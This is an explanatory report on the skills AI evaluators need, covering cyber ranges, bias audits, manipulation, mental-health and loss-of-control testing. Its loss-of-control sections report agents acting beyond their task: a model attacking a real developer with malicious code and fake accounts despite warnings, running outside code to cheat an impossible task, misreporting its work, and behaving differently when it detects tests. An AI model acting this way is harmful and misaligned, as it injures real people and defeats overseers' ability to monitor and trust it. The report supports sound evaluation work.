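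The human times are also uncertain. AISI had only a few measured times for the six longest tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower. Collecting better data would take a lot of specialists' time, since a 12-hour task takes up a day and a half of one specialist's work, and timing one specialist isn't enough. Still, a rough human time is more informative than a label like "hard", which people interpret differently.

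### Zero Energy and the word "hardened"

AISI's ranges became too easy almost as quickly. No model had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences, until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. A later version of that model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker, so the models had to find weaknesses that nobody had placed there deliberately (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve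 Zero Energy*, 2026).

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

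Twelve successes in 12 attempts is a small sample for estimating a success rate. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as low as about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But one genuine success is enough to prove that a model can do the task. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, according to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

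AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the range had automatic defences but no security team watching for intruders. The range was also smaller and tidier than most real networks, with no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked recent security updates. A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. The next version will separately test starting points outside and inside the network.

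These details matter because of how OpenAI defines "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. In a September 2026 system card, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Hardened" roughly means that the defenders have worked to secure the systems.

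AISI concluded that its results supported the Critical rating. Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra on different tasks, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, since a small, carefully built network with no human defenders could count as hardened without being fully hardened. A program can check whether a model broke into a network, but judging whether that network was hardened takes someone who has defended real networks.

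### Building harder tests safely

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Developers have also found that puzzles become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles that Anthropic used from Cybench, a benchmark of public flag puzzles, on every attempt, according to the model's system card. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights tests based on exploiting flaws, such as ExploitBench.

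Replacing an easy test with a harder one takes different people from those who write puzzles. A realistic cyber range needs several operating systems, separate parts of the network, believable documents and working monitoring that all fit together. Ghanem suspected that few good ranges existed because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks of the same kind, which he thought was probably a good thing. Designers also need to start on a replacement before the current test fails, because five months is a long time at the recent rate of progress.

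Harder tests can also be dangerous to run. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI had given the AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and its *Incident Report* describes how some of them took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened limits on internet access, arranged for staff to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests.

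Zero Energy ran without internet access, which made it safer but a little less realistic. A capability tester now has to know how to contain a skilled attacker that works for days without supervision, which is closer to a defender's job than a penetration tester's.

### The supply of testers

People who understand the danger are much easier to find in cyber than in biology. For decades, companies have paid outsiders to attack their networks, and the profession has its own accreditation schemes. Biology has no comparable profession of people hired to test whether biological weapons can be produced.

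DSIT, the UK government department that includes AISI, awarded a contract for research and evaluations of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and when acting on their own (*AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). The contract drew 18 tenders, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, which gives some idea of the interest in this work. Quality counted for 70 per cent of the score and price for 20. DSIT first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million, but the final figure was £5 million.

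Eighteen bids is a good number for such specialised work, though the notice doesn't show how many bidders could have done it well. The department bought through an existing government scheme for AI suppliers, so the bids are better evidence about firms that sell AI services than about penetration testers. The winner, Rethink Priorities UK, belongs to a research organisation, not a security company. Penetration testers are fairly easy to hire, but people who can also build a fair test, get a model to perform at its best and keep it contained are probably much scarcer.

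## What must testers know to find discrimination?

An AI system can discriminate without anyone attacking or misusing it. A company can use a program that ranks job applicants exactly as the seller intended and still turn away good candidates because of their sex or race. Testers have to compare many decisions to see the pattern, because a single case rarely reveals it. If the program rejects one woman, that proves very little, since it rejects plenty of men too. Testing for hacking is different, because one successful break-in is enough to prove that a model can hack a network.

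Even a clear pattern of unequal outcomes may be lawful. In US employment law, a rule has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, such as women. An employer can defend the rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Suppose a company makes applicants lift a 25-kilogram box, and more women than men fail. The test is probably defensible for a job unloading lorries, but not for one in the accounts department.

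Testers need statistics to tell a pattern from chance, and enough discrimination law to know which groups to compare and what counts as a justification. They need to know the language and the groups concerned, since a stereotype may be obvious only to people who grew up with it. They also need to know how the workplace or service runs. For example, *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of bias tests for hiring, lending and hospital triage, included some triage cases labelled as a clear "no". A clinician rejected three of those labels because staff use triage to decide the order in which they see patients, not to turn anyone away. Expert agreement on the labels was 92 per cent for lending but only 67 per cent for triage.

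### The four-fifths guideline

The usual starting point in the US is to compare selection rates. Under a 1978 federal guideline, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has called this "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

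Suppose a program selects 80 of 200 men (40 per cent) and 56 of 200 women (28 per cent). The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.70, which is below four-fifths.

The tester then has to ask whether chance could explain the gap. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's selection rate would be the overall one, 136 out of 400, or 34 per cent. With groups of this size, the gap between the two rates would typically vary by about √(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or 4.7 percentage points, by chance. The actual gap of 12 points is about 2.5 times that, a ratio called *z*. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 90.

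At a smaller company, the program might select 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women. The ratio is 0.75, which also falls below the guideline, but *z* is only about 0.7, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the program had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.875, above the guideline.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a program selects 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,600 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, well above the guideline. But *z* is about 5.8, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance, and 400 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. A tester who reports only the ratio would flag the small company on weak evidence and miss the gap at the large one.

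### What the ratio misses

A program can treat women fairly on average, and Black applicants fairly on average, while treating Black women badly. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply, and the program selects 28 of the Black women and 40 from each other group. It has selected 34 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio for Black applicants against white ones is also 0.85. Both ratios pass, yet the selection rate for Black women is only 0.70 of the rate for any other group.

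Combined groups are smaller, so differences between them are harder to establish. Comparing the 100 Black women with the 100 white men gives a *z* of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding age or disability would shrink the groups further. The tester has to decide which combinations matter enough to collect more data on, which takes some knowledge of who tends to be disadvantaged in the industry.

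The ratio also can't show whether the program chooses well, since a program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. In Burrows (2026), *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, a former chair of the EEOC writes that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" For a program that marks down gaps in employment, the answer depends on whether a gap predicts how well a person does the job. A statistician could test this, but would need a sound measure of good work, which has to come from people who understand the job.

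The law is changing. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including those that contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. However, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), from the employment law firm Constangy, argues that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. States also have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An auditor working from a two-year-old checklist could therefore do the arithmetic correctly but apply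 outdated law.

### Paired testing

Selection rates can differ between groups because the applicants differ. In paired testing, testers avoid this problem by sending the same application twice and changing only a protected trait, or a signal of it such as the name. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

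Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job adverts, using 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether they had a Black or white name. They asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a telephone interview.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94 per cent of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the white-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one. A tester who tried 50 pairs would have seen the answers differ in about three, and could have learned almost nothing from them.

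Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white names. Two of the nine results are not significant under a stricter test that corrects for the number of models. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training caused the reversal, but did not test this. They regard a preference in either direction as unfair. A tester who looked only for the bias that human employers have shown would have passed most of these models.

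Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used paired applications in hiring, lending and triage, and found no reliable effect of race or sex. They made 36 planned comparisons across five models. Even if names had no effect, about two of these would look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the researchers corrected for this, and no difference remained significant. This is compatible with the earlier result, since the two studies used mostly different models and most of the gaps in Gao and colleagues' newer models were about a point or less. Vohra and Ravikiran also couldn't rule out small effects, particularly when models ranked candidates for loans or triage.

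The order of the candidates seemed to matter at least as much as their names. When a model ranked four candidates side by side, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place. When asked what a set of four identical applications was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time, and they ranked all such candidates equal. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so this behaviour does not by itself show that they were hiding a prejudice. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, the models volunteered that it was a bias test only 2 per cent of the time.

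Vohra and Ravikiran, both specialists, nearly mistook a difference between applications for racial discrimination. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Black-named candidates appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers then noticed that the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. When they compared matching applications, the gap shrank to 0.01. Paired testing is designed to prevent this error.

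A name is only one way to signal race, and it may also suggest social class. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that signals of the same group are not interchangeable. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the study used more than 14.8 million prompts, and both the size and the direction of the bias varied with the signal. A tester who knows the group can choose signals that an employer would meet in practice, such as a dialect, a school or a club membership.

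Averages can hide rare failures too. For *Bias in the Tails* (2026), models wrote nearly one million summaries of CVs with different names attached. The names mostly affected the summaries' assessments of the candidates, and the study describes rare but consequential effects that smaller studies might miss. A recruiter who reads only the summary couldn't detect these effects.

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) gave ten bias tests to ten models. Eight of the tests found gender bias related to occupations, but they agreed on the ranking of the models no better than chance. Tests that forced a choice between candidates mostly favoured women, while free writing tended to follow traditional stereotypes. With only ten models and at most 40 questions per test, the study could have missed weak agreement. Still, a tester should choose a format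 close to the product's real use, and an employer choosing a model should be wary of a bias ranking based on one test.

### Testing for bias across cultures

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an in-person event with 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online. Participants tested four models, from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore, in English and regional languages.

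The organisers started by asking the experts which biases mattered in their own countries. Indian participants asked to include caste, and South Koreans asked to include physical appearance. Vietnamese participants wanted to test for bias against the young, because people in Vietnam tend to give older people more respect. A tester using an American checklist might have left out caste and looked for bias against older people instead of the young.

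Most participants were not AI experts, so the organisers trained them to use the testing platform. They told participants to write as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks, and to flag any response they thought was biased and explain why. Trained annotators then decided whether each flagged response counted as biased.

One prompt called for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would recognise a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name, each matched to a vice that fits a local stereotype, but someone unfamiliar with Singapore would miss this. In Thai, testers told a model that an idiom described stubborn older women. The model repeated this false and insulting explanation, although Thais often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced.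 A grader who couldn't read Thai well would probably have missed the error.

At the in-person event, annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flagged responses as biased. The rate was 49.2 per cent in English and 67.2 per cent in the regional languages. These rates cover only the responses that testers flagged, so they don't show how often the models gave biased answers. The higher regional rate may reflect weaker safeguards, as IMDA suggests. But participants may also have been better at drawing out bias in their own language, and different annotators judged the English and regional-language responses.

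About 86 per cent of the successful attempts took one prompt. That suggests bias was easy to find, though the scoring encouraged short attempts by giving three points for success with one prompt and one point for success with three prompts.

IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project. Each country had one annotator for its own language, while staff connected with IMDA judged the English responses. Annotators had to mark each response as harmful or not, and many found borderline cases difficult. In one, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant had flagged this as too narrow, but many people in India look for a partner from a similar culture. IMDA concluded that penalising the model might be unfair, and that having several annotators for each regional language would have helped. (The STAR study tested whether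 graders' own backgrounds change their judgements.)

Cultural knowledge couldn't make up for every weakness in test design. Some prompts forced the model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit crimes. IMDA suspected that the model might be choosing whichever group came first, just as candidates listed first had an advantage in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings. Testers could have checked this by reversing the order, which requires no knowledge of either group.

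### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is a test of whether compulsory bias audits are useful. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and the ratio used in the four-fifths guideline. The groups are sexes, races and combinations of the two, so the audit would pick up the earlier example of Black women. The law doesn't require auditors to test for disability or age bias, and they may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The law sets no pass mark, not even four-fifths, and the calculation doesn't check whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job.

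For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers may use the scores very differently. If an employer interviews only the top ten of 200 applicants, nine of those ten could be men even though half the men and half the women scored above the median.

These calculations need little more than a spreadsheet. Auditors need expertise to choose the data and understand what the results mean. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law largely lets auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

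Gerchick and colleagues examined every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 of them in 44 reports. Just over half had at least one ratio below 0.8, and all of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The law requires auditors to divide by the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1, yet 54 per cent of audits reported at least one that was. Auditors had interpreted differently which group to compare against.

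Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 72 of 200 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. It also rejects 60 applicants who did not give their sex. If all 60 were women, the women's rate falls from 36 to about 28 per cent and the ratio falls to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues made similar worst-case calculations and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed, more realistically, that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent.

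Auditors may also use invented test data if there isn't enough real data. About 16 per cent of the reports did so, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Any competent statistician should have objected, because random scores will usually show little bias whether or not the tool is biased.

It is also hard to know how many employers comply. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent used software to manage applications. They also describe an earlier systematic search by Wright and colleagues, which found just 13 separate audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. But the lack of a published audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers have wide latitude to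 decide whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its work "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, where the department had found one.

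Although these were only possible violations, a gap that wide suggests the department's reviewers lacked the skill, time or instructions to check properly. An official who can't recognise a meaningless audit can confirm only that the employer published something. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, has an interest in stricter enforcement because it produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

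## Which skills do tests for loss of control, manipulation and mental-health harm need?

To test for mental-health harm, testers can turn to clinicians, who already judge how to talk to someone in crisis. For manipulation, they can turn to experimental psychologists, who know how to measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind. Loss of control has no such outside profession, because nobody specialised in checking whether a machine would escape its operators' control until AI made the question practical. The EU buys testing for these risks under separate contracts.

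Some developers have started hiring to fill these gaps. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI red team began in 2019 by attacking machine-learning systems much as a security team would, and now includes a psychologist and a linguist.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can't reliably stop or correct it. Testers look for smaller signs of the same problem, such as an agent that cheats, sabotages work or ignores the limits of its task. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes these tests, which must determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, from capability tests, which measure what it can do. A model could behave honestly in a hundred test runs and still misbehave later.

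Testers first have to build tasks that look like real work. If they want to know whether a coding agent would quietly sabotage a piece of research, a folder with three tidy files and a note marked "confidential" would look like a trap, because real projects are full of half-finished scripts and badly named files. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared records of AISI's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with records from its test scenarios to see whether models could tell the two apart. Building realistic tasks takes both software engineering skills and familiarity with the day-to-day work being imitated.

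They then have to read the record of what the agent did, which may run to hundreds of steps. To find cheating in its cyber tests, AISI used an automated monitor, revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand. It still treats the counts as lower bounds. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems and cheat. A reader who didn't know the task was impossible could have misunderstood the record.

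A model's own account of its work can also mislead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post about quick and tentative tests, peralice (2026) reports that the numbers in the explanations given by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 differed from those in its code. Because the explanations seemed honest, peralice had suspected that the automated graders had wrongly flagged the model for cheating.

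### Telling a mistake from a goal

The hardest part is working out why a model misbehaved. Suppose an agent told to free up disk space deletes a company's only backups. It may have mistaken them for duplicates, or recognised them and deleted them anyway to meet its target. The record of the deletion could look the same in both cases. A tester can rerun the task with the backup folder clearly labelled "only copy". If the agent still deletes it, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

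AISI used this method on its July 2026 security incident, in which AI agents acted against real people during a cyber test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. It had described its targets as simulated "personas", so it might not have realised they were real people.

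For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would be harmful and outside the task.

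With about four facts added, the model answered correctly more than half the time when asked, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

A mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. The results also don't show that the model wanted to hurt anyone, since they fit a model that pursues its task and finds excuses along the way. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and listed 15 kinds of excuse that they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred that the project's owner was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. To see why this inference failed, someone had to know that human programmers use such files too.

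Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, but its size depended on the question. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. Expertise in survey design is useful here because small changes in wording can change the answers.

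### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It makes motives harder to judge, because a model may behave well only because it noticed the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may also behave badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

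A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96 per cent doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96 per cent of runs. Other measures give quite different numbers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. A tester who relied on the model's own disclosures would have missed nearly all of that awareness.

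Testers with access to a model's internal activity can look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and it distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance in each. Anthropic has gone further by looking for cases in which this awareness seemed to affect a choice. It found them in 43 per cent of audit records for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). As cheema fairly objects, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse.

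A model's test results may depend more on its understanding of the test's purpose than on whether it detects the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, whereas most people would fear the opposite. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a wrong one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

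One of peralice's experiments fits this pattern. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The line reveals that the task is a test but also hints at the objective, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also used only one task.

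Evaluation awareness also limited AISI's investigation of the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the reruns because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the reruns, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. The two organisations had worked closely and shared the full records, so more access might not have settled the disagreement.

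### Manipulation

A red teamer can quickly get a chatbot to write a message meant to persuade people, but can't tell by reading it whether it would work. To find out, testers need to run an experiment on people. They have to assign participants at random, include a control group, write neutral questions and keep participants from guessing what answer the researchers want.

Testers also need to recruit enough participants. Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and their answers typically vary by about 25 points around the average. A tester needs about 120 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9-point shift. Having the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two chatbots takes about 9,800 in each group, because halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. A company that tests two models on a few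 hundred people and finds no difference has learned very little about which is more persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that were large enough for such comparisons, with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared participants' views with those of a control group. The average set-up moved opinion by about 9.4 percentage points, and one that combined the most persuasive choices moved it by 15.9.

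Extra training for persuasion increased the models' effect by up to 51 per cent, and different instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. A tester who tried only a model's ordinary version with a plain instruction would therefore have underestimated how persuasive a determined campaigner could make it. However, the models date from 2025, and the participants had agreed to have the conversation, whereas a voter at home can leave it.

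Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. But persuasion isn't necessarily manipulation. A chatbot could produce the same 9-point shift in opinion about a bus lane whether it informed people with accurate accident figures or deceived them with invented ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Psychologists can measure the shift, but testers also need fact-checkers to see how a model achieved it, and a definition of manipulation to decide whether the method was wrong.

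### Mental-health harm

Only a small share of chatbot conversations are about suicide or psychosis, so a random sample contains few of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Testers therefore need clinicians to help write realistic difficult cases as well as judge the answers.

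More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with this work. They wrote ideal responses, analysed or rated the models' answers, or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious situations, and found that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses than the older GPT-4o.

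The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. That sounds better than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Statisticians correct for chance with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI describes the agreement between the clinicians as fair. Agreement of 74 per cent would give a kappa of 0.48 if the clinicians called half of all responses undesirable. If they called only a fifth undesirable, they would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa would fall to 0.19.

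With this much disagreement between clinicians, an audit could hardly distinguish one chatbot from another that gave bad answers twice as often. Suppose each response has a right verdict, and clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often. Agreement of 74 per cent then implies that each clinician is wrong about 15 per cent of the time. If a chatbot gave bad answers 5 per cent of the time, a clinician would mark about 19 per cent of its answers as bad, and most of those would be good. If it gave bad answers 10 per cent of the time, the clinician would mark about 22 per cent as bad. OpenAI's responses came from difficult conversations, so clinicians would probably agree more on ordinary ones.

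If clinicians' errors were independent, taking the majority view of three clinicians would cut the error rate from about 15 to about 6 per cent. But later evidence suggests that the differences between clinicians are not independent errors.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as a minimum. A value of 1 means raters agree perfectly, and a value near 0 means one rater's scores barely predict another's. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD.

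Some psychiatrists also gave consistently harsher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The study suggests that they differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how firmly they thought a chatbot should direct someone. Averaging more ratings doesn't resolve such differences. If an audit sets its pass mark at 4 out of 5, the choice of psychiatrist could decide whether a chatbot passes. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much the profession disagrees, but an auditor should at least report each clinician's ratings separately.

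Other studies from 2026 show how testers can organise clinical judgement. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Of the 1,350 ratings, 23.9 per cent indicated high potential for harm. One clinician had helped to design the simulated users, so the researchers excluded that person's opinions on how realistic those users were. This precaution needs no clinical knowledge, but a clinician new to testing might not think of it.

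In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings and called only 1 per cent of the simulated exchanges clearly artificial. Their ratings of worrying behaviour correlated moderately (0.49) with an AI judge's.

### How settled are the standards?

Of the three risks, manipulation has the most settled measurement methods. Another team can repeat a randomised experiment and check whether opinions shift by a similar amount. Researchers disagree about which shifts count as manipulation, and a larger sample can't resolve that.

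Mental-health professionals have training and clinical guidelines, but they may disagree most where a mistake could be fatal. The clinicians who worked on *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, met to align their grading. They had difficulty agreeing on the right balance between safety approaches and concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective. An auditor can still apply a stated standard, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicide, as long as nobody mistakes it for a consensus on good care.

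The standards for loss of control are the least settled. AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent", and testers don't agree on how much to discount a result when the model suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 said this while attacking a real person. They don't offer an equivalent rule for good behaviour, which a developer would want an auditor to certify.

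## How much does the tester's expertise change what is found, and can AI supply it?

A study can show that expertise helps only if it compares different kinds of tester on the same model. Suppose ten canning teachers get 30 dangerous answers out of a chatbot. The chatbot is dangerous, but ten people with no training might have got 28. Many red-teaming publications describe what a single team found, so while they are good evidence about the model, they are weak evidence about whether the testers' expertise made a difference.

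### Testers from the groups at risk

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study at Google DeepMind, made a comparison of this kind. It counted belonging to a group as a form of expertise, because people usually know the insults and stereotypes aimed at them. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each one to make it break a particular rule. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. The study assigned half of these attacks to members of the named group and the rest to other people.

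Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed widely, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The raters usually belonged to the group under attack, but the researchers also had outsiders rate some conversations.

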